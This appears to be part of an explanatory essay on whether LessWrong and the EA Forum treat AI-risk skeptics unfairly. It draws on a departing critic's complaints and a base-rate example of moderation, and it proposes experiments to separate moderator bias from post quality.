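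Some critics prefer journals for other reasons. According to *Disciplined iconoclasm*, an EA Forum post, the philosopher David Thorstad has praised academic publishing for the scrutiny it applies to ideas and warned against relying too much on blogs and forums. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that AI safety researchers avoided academia's drawbacks by building their own intellectual world but may have lost some of its strengths. A network analysis of more than 6,000 papers found separation in formal research too. Researchers in AI safety and in AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as discrimination, mostly keep to their own field and have only fragile links to the other.

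### Why one critic lost heart

People who leave rarely explain why, but an EA Forum user called Yarrow did so at length in 2025. Yarrow had felt at home in effective altruism from about 2015 to 2018, when it was mainly about global poverty, and still cared about effective charities and animals. But Yarrow strongly disagreed with predictions that human-level AI was near and thought the subject had taken over both the movement and the forum.

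Yarrow also complained that LessWrong's culture and jargon had spread to the EA Forum, that people had played down sexual harassment and racism in the comments, and that some had excused bad behavior in the Nonlinear dispute. In Yarrow's view, members thought too highly of themselves and treated ideas from popular forum posts as if researchers had tested them in journals for 20 years.

None of these complaints was about a moderator deleting a post or banning someone. Some would support stricter moderation. Yarrow, for example, wanted less tolerance for certain comments. Protecting everyone's right to post does little for someone who no longer wants to talk to the other users.

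Two of the replies were friendly. One person defended the focus on AI but thought Yarrow's voice was important and hoped Yarrow would stay. Another shared the feeling and suggested showing a more even mix of causes on the forum.

Yarrow has also used the forum to check some rationalists' flattering claim that LessWrong saw the COVID-19 pandemic coming before most people. In Yarrow's timeline, LessWrong's most prominent early advice to prepare came on February 28, 2020. Canada's health minister had told people to stockpile food and medicine two days earlier, and *The New York Times* had reported on February 2 that experts thought a pandemic was likely. Losing a critic like Yarrow would deprive a forum of a useful check on its beliefs, and that loss wouldn't appear in any moderation log.

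### Separating bias from quality

Even an unbiased moderator might reject more skeptics than supporters, because skeptical newcomers are less likely to know the usual replies. Suppose 100 skeptics and 100 supporters each submit a first post, and 30 of the skeptics' posts and 60 of the supporters' are good. A moderator who never makes a mistake will reject 70 skeptics and 40 supporters. Anyone who looked only at the rejected posts would find almost twice as many from skeptics as from supporters and might wrongly suspect bias.

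*From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of how people discuss AI risk, describes LessWrong's review of first posts as gatekeeping that deters low-effort writing and selects for rigor. This may be true, but it assumes that moderators can recognize rigor in someone who disagrees with them. Voters have a similar problem, since the study reports that more than half of LessWrong's members work in computing and about 64% accept consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. A participant in *The commenting restrictions on LessWrong seem bad* was confident that commenters could mostly tell which arguments were productive, but people with such similar backgrounds could agree about quality simply because they share blind spots.

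An older LessWrong discussion contains a sharper version of this worry. After readers criticized a dissenting user for a factual error, the user asked whether they would have been as harsh if they had agreed with the message. The user thought bias worked mainly through such double standards. Critics who no longer expect a fair hearing also put less care into their writing, so the bias eventually makes their posts worse. If this happens often, a researcher who compares only posts of equal quality will miss some of the harm.

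The forums could test for a double standard by writing two versions of a short argument with a known flaw, identical except that one concludes that AI is very dangerous and the other that it isn't. Two randomly chosen groups of users would each rate one version. If the alarming version scored higher, the quality of the reasoning couldn't explain the difference.

LessWrong's list of rejections is anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether a rejected skeptic tried again. The site's staff could count how many did, and could compare skeptics with supporters whose posts were about equally weak, but they don't seem to have published any such figures. Wikipedia is easier to study because it publicly keeps almost every edit, including undone ones, under the name or IP address of whoever made it. Researchers can therefore see which newcomers come back after someone undoes their first edits.

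The existing evidence can't show whether a skeptic with a good argument does worse on these forums than a supporter with an equally good one. An experiment on current users would miss the critics who never posted. To reach them, someone would have to survey people outside the forums, such as AI researchers who have read LessWrong but never written there, and ask what stopped them.
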